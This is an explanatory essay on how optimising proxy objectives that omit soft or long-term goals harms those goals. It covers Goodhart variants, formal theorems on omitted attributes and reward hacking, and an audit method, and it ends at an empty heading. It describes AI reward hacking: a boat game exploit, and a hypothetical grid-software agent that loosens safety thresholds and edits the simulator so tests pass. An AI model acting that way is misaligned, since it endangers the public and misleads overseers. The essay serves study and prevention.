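# Proxy objectives that omit long-term and soft goals

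## Proxy objectives, soft goals and short horizons

A content feed is the ranked list of posts, videos or articles that a website assembles for each visitor. The software ranks items by a score, and the simplest score is how likely the visitor is to click on each one. But the company wants more than clicks. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a feed designer who cares about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of what they see and the well-being of the community. Revenue is easy to measure. Engagement quality and diversity take effort and money to measure, and community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

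That example illustrates most of the terms used in this subject. The *true objective* is everything the designer or user cares about, whether or not anyone has written it down. An *attribute* is a feature of the world that matters to the true objective, such as revenue or diversity. The *proxy objective* is the measurable stand-in that engineers train or tell the system to maximise, in this case clicks. An *omitted attribute* is one that the proxy leaves out, such as community well-being. Community well-being is also a *soft goal*, meaning a goal with no clear-cut test of whether anyone has met it. The *horizon* is how far into the future the effects of an action count. A feed that learns only from clicks has a horizon of seconds, so if a user tires of the site in January and leaves in March, the departure does not affect January's rankings.

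The true objective is an idealisation, and users, advertisers and owners will disagree about what belongs in it. The philosopher Sven Neth assumes it is too complicated for anyone to write down. But the idea does not require exact numbers. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that we only need to be able to rank some states of the world above others to claim that a system has made things worse.

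### How a consideration drops out

Some goals are left out of an objective because nobody thought to state them. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) quotes the roboticist Dorsa Sadigh on what people want from a self-driving car. They first answer "collision avoidance", but turn out to have many other preferences, since an extremely safe car is also a slow one. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a boat-racing video game in which the AI company OpenAI rewarded a system for points. The system scored highly by circling the targets that gave points and never finished the race, presumably because finishing had seemed too obvious to include in the objective.

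In other cases the designer knows about the attribute and has a good measure of it, but the records stop too early. *Short-horizon data* is training data or feedback recorded before an action's later effects were visible. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite research suggesting that a social network which optimises click rates may damage its own long-term engagement, a risk that Facebook had acknowledged by 2016. The network can easily count the users who come back next year, but it has to rank content before that count exists.

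Other attributes lack an agreed measure. The term "softgoal" comes from requirements engineering, the work of establishing what a software system has to do, where a 1992 framework used it for goals such as usability and security. Li, Horkoff and colleagues (2014), in *Non-functional Requirements as Qualities, with a Spice of Ontology*, show that softness comes in degrees. One requirement in their dataset is for search results "in an acceptable time", which an engineer can firm up to eight seconds or less. Another is for an interface that is "appealing to callers and supervisors", which some users may find appealing and others may not. Li and colleagues also observe that most requests, even functional ones, are soft when people first make them. For example, "Upon request, the system shall schedule a meeting" doesn't specify whether weekends count or what happens in a power cut. Follow-up questions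 can therefore remove a good deal of softness, but they don't remove disagreement between people.

These cases overlap (community well-being is both slow to change and hard to define), but they are worth distinguishing because they need different work. Interviewing more users can reveal an attribute that nobody had listed, but it cannot provide next year's data. Effort is also a factor in all of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that designers may knowingly leave a gap because closing it takes too much engineering, or because they expect to know more later.

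### Why "ignores" is too mild a word

Community well-being may change under a click-ranking system that ignores it, depending on what is needed to maintain it.

Screen space and readers' attention are limited, so a headline written to provoke clicks takes a place that a careful local report could have had. If the report supports the community but earns fewer clicks, replacing it raises the score, which doesn't count the loss to the community. The same reasoning applies to every place on the screen, so the replacements continue until nothing is left to trade for more clicks. In the formal model of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, which the next section works through, an optimiser that settles on a final state drives every omitted attribute to its lowest possible value. In Neth's academic example, a department that maximises its publication count floods journals with variations of the same paper,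 because significance and originality take time that could go into more papers.

In a short online comment, *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimises over *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may dislike the result very much. The word "often" matters because some omitted attributes rise along with the proxy and so come to no harm. For example, people tend to give up on pages that load slowly, so a feed that maximises clicks will tend to favour fast pages even if its objective doesn't include loading speed.

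Judging an objective therefore requires listing the attributes it leaves out and separating those that compete with the proxy for time, space, money or attention from those that help to produce it. An omitted attribute that has risen along with the proxy may not keep doing so, because the pattern was observed under particular conditions and hard optimisation tends to change them.

### Goodhart's law and its four variants

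In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that a pattern found in past statistics is likely to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This pressure is *optimisation pressure*, or how hard and how long a system searches for higher scores on its objective. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that go by the law's name.

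*Regressional* Goodhart requires nothing but noise. Suppose the proxy *M* equals the goal *G* plus a random error *X*. Picking the cases with the highest *M* picks cases with high *G*, and also cases where the error happened to be large. If *G* and *X* are independent and normally distributed around zero, the expected goal at a proxy score of *m* is

$$E[G \mid M=m] = m\,\frac{\sigma_G^2}{\sigma_G^2+\sigma_X^2}$$

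where the two σ² terms are the variances of the goal and the error. With equal variances, a score of 10 points to a true value of about 5. The example in *Embedded Agency* (2019) is a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Taller players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is probably not the best one. The team is disappointed. It is still better off than if it had picked at random.

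*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when selecting for a proxy leads to conditions where its old relationship to the goal no longer holds. Near the ground, wind speed usually increases with height, so an engineer looking for wind can use height as a guide. Above the atmospheric boundary layer that relationship changes, and building higher may no longer find more wind.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone acts on the proxy but the action does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models optimised against a learned scoring model, gives a hypothetical example. Longer answers are often better because informative answers tend to be long, so the scoring model learns to favour length. Optimising against it then produces longer answers that are no better.

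*Adversarial* Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. In the standard story, which may not be true, British authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and some residents bred cobras to collect it.

*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects to this scheme on the grounds that "adversarial" is too broad to be of much use and that the regressional variant does not resemble the original law. The second objection has some force for a designer, since ordinary noise makes a proxy less accurate without making it dangerous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two cases in a way that matters more in practice. Under its weak law, over-optimising the measure is useless for the true goal. Its strong law covers the harmful case, *proxy failure*, in which raising the proxy further lowers the true objective.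 The paper proves that the outcome depends on the tail of the distribution of discrepancies between measure and goal, and that optimisation can become counter-productive if very large discrepancies are not especially rare.

Omission mostly produces the regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a case they call an ignored additional cause, in which the goal depends on both the metric and a factor that the designer left out. In the feed example, the team counts clicks and treats everything else that makes the feed valuable, including community well-being, as random variation. As long as well-being varies independently of clicks, this is a fair approximation that only makes the proxy noisier. Competition for space on the screen ends that independence. The harder the system pushes for clicks, the lower well-being falls, so what the team treated as random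 now moves in one direction, which is extremal Goodhart. Omission also lets other people manipulate the factors left out. The cobra breeders changed the number of live cobras, which the authorities had assumed was fixed. Publishers who write headlines to suit a ranking system do much the same.

### Omission, mismeasurement and tampering

An objective can include everything its designer wants and still fail through mismeasurement. *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 management article, describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. The company tracked accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers complained about underpayment but not overpayment, so the measure missed overpayments, and new employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" Neth points to two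 related problems, in which a proxy gives the right attributes the wrong weights or tracks something merely correlated with what people want.

Tampering instead changes the metric itself. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher alters the grades, which leaves learning unchanged. A program that generated fake clicks would tamper with a feed's metric in the same way. The common term *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the proxy in ways that defeat its purpose, covers both fake clicks and the circling boat, which exploited an omission.

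The right fix depends on what went wrong. The insurance company needed a more accurate measure, perhaps an audit of a random sample of claims. A school where grades have been altered needs to control who can edit them. Adding another attribute to the objective would not have solved either problem. Conversely, making a click counter perfectly accurate and tamper-proof would do nothing for community well-being, which clicks don't measure.

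### Rewards and contracts among people

Managers faced this problem long before software engineers did. Kerr starts from the premise that people and animals find out which activities earn rewards and then do those, "often to the virtual exclusion of activities not rewarded". Universities hope for good teaching but reward publications, and firms hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings. Two of the causes Kerr lists, a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much weight on whatever is highly visible, are close to the soft-goal problem. A third is hypocrisy, where the rewarder wanted the rewarded behavior all along.

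*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) replies that organisations frequently have to serve contradictory goals, and that rewarding one while hoping for the other can be a sensible way to do it. That may well be right about organisations, but it works because employees know what their employer hopes for as well as what it rewards. Kerr concedes that some people will do a good job without any formal incentive, but then the employer is "only a fortunate bystander". A system that maximises a proxy receives the reward but no information about what its designers hope for.

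Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, a computer scientist and a legal scholar, explain how law and culture fill the gaps in contracts between people. A complete contract would specify what the agent receives for every action in every state of the world. No one can write one, because people cannot foresee every situation, cannot describe some of them unambiguously, and could not prove others to a court. For example, a promise to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday does not mention hurricanes or rotten peas. Incomplete contracts still mostly work. Suppose a contract pays a worker for each box carried across a room and does not mention vases. If a vase stands in the way, the worker walks around it, because a court may award damages for a broken vase, employers talk to one another, and the worker would feel bad about breaking it. Law and culture thus supply the term missing from the contract.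 A robot that learned to move boxes for reward in an empty room has no such term and goes straight through the vase.

A general instruction to disturb as little as possible does not replace background norms. If the boxes hold medical equipment for trauma patients, people would accept a broken vase, unless the vase is sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution will have to draw on norms from outside the objective. A language model trained on human writing can explain why one should avoid the vase, but it may not give that norm weight when making a decision. A training objective that rewards only the number of boxes moved still favours the direct route, even if the vase is in the way.

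### The order of work

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". If so, a designer cannot wait for a complete list of attributes before starting. The sensible first step is to predict the damage by asking how scarce the resources that the system allocates are, how hard it will optimise, and how far an unprotected attribute could fall. The designer can answer these questions roughly before knowing exactly what is missing, and can use the answers to decide how much effort to put into finding omissions. The next step is to look for them by studying past failures and asking both users and the people whom the system affects but does not serve.

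Designers can add some of the omitted goals they find to the objective. A slow outcome may have an early sign that predicts it, and a soft goal may have a measure that most people can accept. The available protection for the other goals, including any the designers missed, is to optimise the objective less hard, much as economists recommend weaker bonuses for employees whose most important duties are difficult to measure.

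## What optimisation does to an omitted value

Optimisation endangers an omitted attribute only under certain conditions, which are easy to see in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simple model. Later work has corrected parts of the model and reached similar conclusions from quite different starting points.

### The model

A state of the world is a list of $L$ numbers, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$, one for each attribute that the true objective depends on. The state's *true utility*, $U(s)$, is its value under the true objective. The designer can include only $J < L$ of the attributes in the proxy objective, and the *proxy utility* $\tilde U$ depends only on those. $U$ increases whenever any attribute increases and the others stay the same, and so does $\tilde U$ for the attributes it includes.

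Resources limit which states are possible. A cost function $c(s)$ rises with every attribute, and a state is feasible only if $c(s) \le 0$. Lowering any attribute therefore frees resources for the others, but each attribute $i$ has a lower bound $b_i$.

The system starts from a feasible state and changes the world gradually. The model does not specify the system's path. It assumes only *complete optimisation*, which means that the proxy utility eventually approaches the highest value the constraints allow.

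### Omitted attributes end at their minimum

If a system settles on a final state $s^*$, then by Theorem 1 every omitted attribute $k$ is at its lower bound in that state ($s^*_k = b_k$).

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that an omitted attribute $k$ is still above its lower bound in $s^*$, and lower it by a small amount $\varepsilon$. The proxy utility stays the same, because it doesn't depend on $k$. The cost falls:

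$$c(s^* - \varepsilon e_k) < c(s^*) \le 0$$

Here $e_k$ is the vector with a 1 in position $k$ and 0 everywhere else. Because $c$ is continuous, the freed resources can pay for a small increase $\delta$ in some attribute $j$ that the proxy does include. That gives a new state:

$$s' = s^* - \varepsilon e_k + \delta e_j$$

The new state $s'$ is feasible, and $\tilde U(s') > \tilde U(s^*)$. So $s^*$ does not maximise proxy utility, which contradicts complete optimisation.

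This argument holds regardless of the relative sizes of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. A change that slightly increases revenue still raises the proxy, even if it greatly reduces well-being.

The proof doesn't use true utility, so the theorem shows what happens to the omitted attributes but not whether that outcome is bad. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concede that the result "may not even be suboptimal". Neth points out that the theorem therefore also covers a proxy that shares no attributes with the true objective. Suppose people care only about $x$, and a designer uses $y$ as the proxy because the two have been correlated in the past. If $x$ and $y$ compete for resources, maximising $y$ drives $x$ to its minimum, however strong the past correlation was.

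### The content feed in numbers

In the feed example, revenue ($A$), engagement quality ($B$), diversity ($C$) and community well-being ($D$) count equally, so true utility is $A+B+C+D$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cap the sum of the squares of the four attributes at 100 to represent limited attention and screen space. Because of the squaring, each further unit of an attribute uses up more of that total than the last. The designers can measure revenue and engagement quality, so the proxy is $A+B$.

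The table shows one possible path. The path, the starting point and the lower bound of zero for each attribute are illustrative and do not come from the paper, although the paper's feed also starts with high diversity and well-being.

| Revenue $A$ | Engagement quality $B$ | Diversity $C$ | Well-being $D$ | Proxy $A+B$ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 4 | 17 |
| 3.5 | 3.5 | 6 | 6 | 7 | 19 |
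| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.74 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the proxy helps at first. The feed starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity, so giving up a little diversity frees enough resources to gain about three times that amount in revenue. The best feasible state is in the third row, where a small amount of one attribute can be exchanged for the same amount of another. The system continues past this state because the proxy can still rise. By the fifth row, a small gain in revenue requires giving up seven times as much diversity. The last step adds 0.14 to the proxy and removes two units of diversity and well-being.

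Someone who watched only the proxy would see it rise steadily from 4 to 14.1, with no sign of the turn at 10. True utility also ends lower than it started, at 14.1 compared with 17. Because the four attributes enter the sums in the same way, maximising a proxy made from any other pair would lead to the same true utility of 14.1.

The gradual rise and fall depends on the path the system takes. The model also allows the system to move early on to (2.1, 2.1, 0, 0), which raises the proxy from 4 to 4.2 but lowers true utility from 17 to 4.2.

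### When the loss has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which the damage can be as large as you like. Call optimisation *u-costly* if true utility ends at $u$ or below as the proxy utility approaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two statements are equivalent:

- For every number $u$, the set of states with $c(s) \le 0$ and $U(s) \ge u$ is compact.
- For every $u$, every continuous and strictly increasing proxy that leaves out at least one attribute, and every omitted attribute $k$, there is a threshold $B$ such that optimisation is $u$-costly whenever the lower bound $b_k$ is below $B$.

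A set of this kind is *compact* if it is closed, meaning that it includes its edges, and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. In the first statement, compactness means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either requires more resources than are available or makes the world worse than $u$. The set ignores the lower bounds, which matters below.

Compactness leads to harm because it limits how high proxy utility can go while true utility stays acceptable. For any minimum acceptable level of true utility, compactness guarantees that one of the feasible states at or above that level has the highest proxy utility. From that state, the system can still lower an omitted attribute and use the freed resources to raise the proxy, provided that the attribute has room to fall. The resulting state has a higher proxy utility than any acceptable state, so it cannot be acceptable. A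 system that keeps raising its proxy must therefore eventually push true utility below the minimum.

Proposition 1 gives a more familiar condition that is enough for compactness, namely diminishing returns. It uses the *sensitivity* of an attribute, which is how much true utility a small amount of resources buys when spent on that attribute:

$$\frac{\partial U / \partial s_i}{\partial c / \partial s_i}$$

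The set is compact if $U$ and $c$ are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, the marginal cost of every attribute stays above some fixed positive number, and each attribute's sensitivity never increases and tends to zero as the attribute grows.

In the feed, the sensitivity of an attribute at level $s_i$ is $1/(2s_i)$. At the start, this is 0.25 for revenue and 0.08 for diversity, so moving resources towards revenue is a good idea. At (5, 5, 5, 5), all four sensitivities are 0.1. By (7, 7, 1, 1), the sensitivity of revenue has fallen to 0.07 and that of diversity has risen to 0.5, but the proxy still favours revenue.

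A NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper complained that the assumptions of strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and called the requirement of separate terms "incredibly strong". The second complaint seems right for many soft goals. Diversity in a feed is worth more when the individual posts are good, and a sum of separate terms can't express that. But Proposition 1 gives only sufficient conditions, so an objective that doesn't meet them may still fail in the same way.

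### How far an attribute can fall

Neth raises two objections to Theorem 2. One is that it guarantees harm only if the lower bound of an omitted attribute is low enough, which might not be true in a real case. In the feed table, the attributes cannot fall below zero, so true utility is still 14.1 when the proxy reaches its maximum. Maximising the proxy would therefore have improved a feed that started with a true utility of 12.

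The other objection is that compactness rules out any true utility that is bounded below, meaning that there is a limit to how bad things can get. If every state has a utility of at least $u$, the condition $U(s) \ge u$ excludes nothing, so the remaining set contains every feasible state, however low its attributes, and isn't compact. But a limit on how bad things can get doesn't prevent proxy failure. Neth takes a case that satisfies compactness and maps its utility into the range from 0 to 1 without changing the ranking of states. Compactness then fails, but the system ends in the same state and people still prefer the alternatives.

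Neth replaces compactness with two conditions that are easier to check.

*Minimal Balance* holds if every feasible state with the highest true utility has at least one omitted attribute above its lower bound. By Theorem 1, all omitted attributes end at their lower bounds, so under Minimal Balance the system can't end in one of these states. Its final state may still be better than the present one.

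*Actual Balance* holds if some omitted attribute is above its lower bound in the starting state $s_0$ and every feasible state with that attribute at its lower bound is worse than $s_0$. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the system leaves things worse than if it had never run.

Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank against the starting state, so neither condition requires exact utilities. A designer who can't put a number on community well-being may still be confident that a feed with none of it would be worse than today's, however much revenue it earned.

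Neth's main example has two attributes, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$, neither of which can fall below zero. True utility is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$, and the constraint is

$$2^x + 2^y \le 20$$

Maximising $x$ pushes $y$ down to 0, which leaves $2^x \le 19$ and so $x \approx 4.25$. True utility therefore ends at about 4.25 from any starting point. A world that starts at (3, 3), with a true utility of 6, ends up worse, while one that starts at (2, 2), with a true utility of 4, ends up slightly better. Minimal Balance holds in both cases, because the best feasible state is at about (3.32, 3.32), but Actual Balance holds only for the start at (3, 3). If the lower bound on beauty were −5 instead of 0, the same optimisation would end with a true utility of about −0.7, and the world would end up worse from either starting point.

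Actual Balance is sufficient for harm but not necessary. The feed, which starts at a utility of 17, narrowly fails the condition because a feed with no well-being could reach 17.3 by dividing its resources equally among the other three attributes. The system doesn't divide them this way because its proxy also omits diversity. When a proxy omits several attributes, it is more useful to compare the present state with the best state in which all the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds. For the feed, these states have utilities of 17 and 14.1.

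Neth defines *ideal proxy loss* as the highest feasible true utility minus the true utility at the proxy's maximum. In the example of happiness and beauty, it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.4. Finding the true objective, including what the proxy omits, and maximising it is the better choice if the work involved reduces utility by less than this.

Sometimes an omission does no harm. In another of Neth's cases, the constraint is $x + y \le 5$, true utility is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. Theorem 1 still applies, so $x$ falls to its lower bound. But giving up a unit of $x$ always allows one more unit of $y$, which adds twice as much to true utility, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility, whatever the lower bounds are. The designer still has to choose the right attribute, because with lower bounds of zero, a proxy of $x$ would give a true utility of 5, when 10 was possible.

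### Can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Neth's harmless case raises the hope that a designer could simplify an objective in a way that is guaranteed to be safe. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, investigate when such a guarantee is possible. They study *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation, and they write $J(\pi)$ for the total reward that policy $\pi$ can expect. A proxy reward and a true reward are *hackable* if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

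$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise it while lowering the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the two rewards are *unhackable*, and raising the proxy reward never lowers the true reward.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom but omits the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the other two clean. When the rooms in the proxy are equally valuable, leaving others out is safe as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than a single included one. Several small omissions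 can therefore be unsafe together even if each would be safe alone.

This kind of safety is rare among policies that choose actions at random. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the set of available policies contains an *open set*, roughly a region in which every action probability can vary a little in every direction, then two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies identically, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same expected value. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often a policy takes each action in each state. If the proxy's weights differ from the true ones in any way that affects the ranking, some small adjustment of those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. Considering only policies that score well on the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones, doesn't help, because both sets contain open sets.

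If the list of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but ranks some policies differently. For example, the proxy may treat two unequal policies as equal. The set of all deterministic policies in a finite environment is one such list.

These results cover only environments with finitely many states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. More importantly, a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked, because the definition counts any disagreement between the two rewards, including cases where training would never find the better policy. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. So the theorem shows that a designer who drops a term from a reward usually can't have an absolute guarantee, but it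 doesn't show how likely harm is.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a less strict definition of reward hacking that is closer to Actual Balance. An optimised policy counts as reward hacking only if it earns less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. This comparison is usually more relevant to someone deciding whether to deploy a system.

A proxy that includes every attribute people care about can also fail. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider proxies that rise with every such attribute but exchange them at the wrong rates. A state is efficient if no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that if the feasible states are bounded and at least one efficient state has a true utility of $\eta$ or less, then some proxy that includes every attribute will lead a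 strong optimiser to a true utility of at most $\eta$. In the feed, the state (10, 0, 0, 0) is efficient and has a true utility of 10, so a badly weighted proxy with all four attributes could do worse than the one that leaves out two. The theorem shows that such proxies exist, but Cross and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show that training is likely to produce one.

### How much a designer would have to specify

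*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes the problem in terms of information. In its model, a designer has a true reward $r^*$, which gives every possible outcome a value between −1 and 1, but supplies a proxy reward $\hat r$ before the system has learned how its environment works. The system then learns the environment and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards are *consequentialist*, meaning they depend only on outcomes and not on how the system brought them about. The model has no list of attributes and no cost function.

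Marklund and colleagues call any value below a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ catastrophic, and they set that threshold between two baselines. The *contemporary value* $V_0$ is the best expected true reward from a policy chosen without any information about the environment or the designer's wishes. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained control network falls over, which is useless but leaves the world as it was. The *primordial value* $\bar V$ is the best expected true reward from a fully competent system that maximises a reward unrelated to what the designer wants. It is typically far lower, because a very capable robot with an arbitrary goal might change the world beyond recognition.

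If the system's expected true reward is to reach $V^\dagger$, the proxy must satisfy

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sup_o p_{\text{att}}(o)} \; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\big\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The left-hand side is the mutual information between the two rewards, which is the number of bits the proxy contains about the true reward. The designer has to supply at least that many bits through code, written principles or human ratings. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the probability that a capable system trying to bring about outcome $o$ would succeed, averaged over possible environments, and the formula uses the most attainable outcome. The other factor is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here it compares two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$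 and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward in the primordial case. The divergence grows as safe outcomes become rarer.

Intuitively, the product arises because the designer must convey enough information to identify a safe outcome, and must do so many times, since nobody knows in advance which safe outcomes the environment will allow.

The bound depends heavily on the values assumed. With a threshold of 0.5, a primordial term of 0.01 and a one-in-a-million chance for the most attainable outcome, it comes to about 2.3 million bits, or roughly 290 kilobytes, which any designer could supply. Marklund and colleagues get prohibitive amounts by assuming that safe outcomes are far rarer. To illustrate, they suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions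 of outcomes, but these figures are not measured.

The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent and identically distributed, so learning the value of one outcome gives no information about any other. Human values are not like that, and reward models learned from ratings work only because judgements carry over between similar cases. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into groups, with perfect generalisation within a group and none between groups. They argue that the bound can remain very large, but leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. Whether a fixed objective can be safe in practice depends largely on this open question. The theorem further assumes that what the designer values is independent of what the system can bring about.

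The explanation of where the danger comes from is more persuasive than the numbers. Consider a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. An incompetent agent is fairly safe, since it would struggle to get a change accepted. A competent agent scored on the number of outages and on passing simulation tests might notice that most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. It could then loosen the thresholds to reduce outages and edit the simulator so that the tests still pass. The risk of a catastrophic blackout would rise while both measures improved. Editing the simulator is tampering, but loosening the thresholds improves the score simply because the proxy counts shutdowns and omits the harm they prevent. A designer who foresaw this trick could rule it out, but a more capable agent would have others to choose from.

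### Testing the shared assumptions

Real systems don't optimise their objectives completely. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that a trained model almost never fully satisfies its training objective, because the model may be unable to represent the best possible behaviour, its training data are a finite sample of the situations it will meet, and training ends before it finds the best available settings. Neth notes that outside events, which the system doesn't control, may also keep an omitted attribute from reaching its minimum.

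Incomplete optimisation can help a great deal. The feed would have been in the best possible state if it had stopped at a proxy of 10. But optimisation doesn't reliably fall short where an omitted attribute needs protection, and a better model or a longer training run shrinks the shortfall. Maier and colleagues treat such shortfalls as an additional gap between what the developer wants and what the system does. As in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's results, whether stronger optimisation becomes harmful depends on how often that gap is extremely large. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends those results by dropping the assumption that the gap is independent of the goal, and adds a "benign" case to the harmful ones. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow along every dimension that the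 objective leaves free. That worry is reasonable, but they also hold that nobody can measure the gap in advance, so the evidence doesn't settle which case applies.

Theorem 1 assumes that every omitted attribute competes with the proxy for resources, so it doesn't cover attributes that help to produce the proxy, such as fast-loading pages. Marklund and colleagues' model doesn't require this competition. In that model, a sufficiently capable system can do damage simply because very few of the outcomes it can reach are good.

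**A fixed proxy.** All the results about lasting harm assume that nobody revises the objective. Another NeurIPS reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper objected that engineers build systems for specific tasks, and that they test and adjust the objective until performance is acceptable. The first point is dated now that companies deploy general-purpose agents, but the point about revision still stands. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that updating the proxy often enough can prevent the loss, under assumptions that Neth doubts. Revision also works only if somebody notices the harm in time. A team that reviews its metrics every week gets no warning from an attribute that declines over a year, so the assumption of a fixed proxy is most realistic for omitted long-term outcomes.

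**Long-run results.** Theorem 1 describes where the process ends but not how fast it gets there. Neth notes that a rate would require assumptions about the route. In the feed example, for instance, true utility rises along one route until the proxy reaches 70 per cent of its maximum, but collapses almost at once along the other. Experiments show that the problem also occurs before the limit. Skalse and colleagues cite a study of hand-built flawed proxies in nine settings, which found reward hacking in five. They also describe cases in which the true reward rose along with the proxy and then fell suddenly, so a good early record is weak evidence that an omission is safe.

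### Questions to ask about an omission

The pressure described by Theorem 1 is absent if worsening an omitted attribute would free nothing the proxy could use. This is worth rechecking whenever the system gains new abilities, because a coding agent that can edit safety thresholds can make trade-offs that a human operator would never have considered.

Omitting attributes from a proxy is dangerous under strong optimisation if the present is better than a state in which the proxy is at its maximum and all the omitted attributes are at their lower bounds. A rough ranking of the two states is enough, but it has to use the real lower bounds. These depend on laws, physical limits and other people's actions, not on how far the attributes have fallen before.

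Trading an omitted attribute for gains on the proxy may be good at first but terrible later if the proxy has diminishing returns or the attribute becomes more valuable as it runs out. Most soft goals probably behave this way. A constant rate of exchange, as in Neth's harmless case, is the exception, and assuming one requires evidence.

Whether anyone would notice before the damage was done depends on how fast the system can change and how slowly the omitted attribute shows harm. If a feed retrains every day and a community takes a year to fall apart, the team won't notice in time unless it finds an earlier sign of trouble.

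## Finding the considerations an objective leaves out

Someone has to identify an omitted attribute before anyone can estimate how far it might fall. Designers can find many omissions by questioning people before the system runs, and others by examining the highest-scoring outputs.

### An audit in five steps

1. List everyone the system affects and what each of them could lose, including people who never use it. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, recommend developing predictive algorithms with the people they are likely to affect. They give the example of the statistician Kristian Lum, who studies algorithms that help to set bail and has invited people affected by such decisions to speak at academic conferences. It also helps to look at what the model of the problem has dropped. Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum (2023), in *Optimization's Neglected Normative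 Commitments*, point out that a transit planner's model may reduce a bus to a capacity, a route and a fuel level. Wheelchair access is then missing before anyone has chosen an objective.

2. Ask a careful expert what they would refuse to trade away for a higher score. Open questions about goals tend to produce short lists, like that of the car buyers who first mention only collision avoidance. A specific exchange is harder to answer carelessly: would you accept a patch that fixes the bug if nobody else on the team could follow it? A firm refusal can become a *guardrail*, a measure that must not fall below a set level while the system maximises another.

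3. Give the highest-scoring outputs to experts who don't know the scores or who produced the work. Mix in some work of known quality. Experts disagree with one another, and the rate at which they reject good work shows how much of their criticism is noise.

4. Track a few measures that nobody optimises. A measure that earns rewards is no longer independent evidence about the system.

5. Look for anything that worsens as the score rises. Compare successive versions of the system, or outputs with different scores, and do so separately for each affected group.

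The interviews come first because steps 4 and 5 can only use attributes that somebody has thought to measure. In blind review, an expert may object to something nobody had listed. None of the five steps can detect an effect that hasn't happened yet, so forecasts from early data are also needed to find slow harms.

### Predicted cost and medical need

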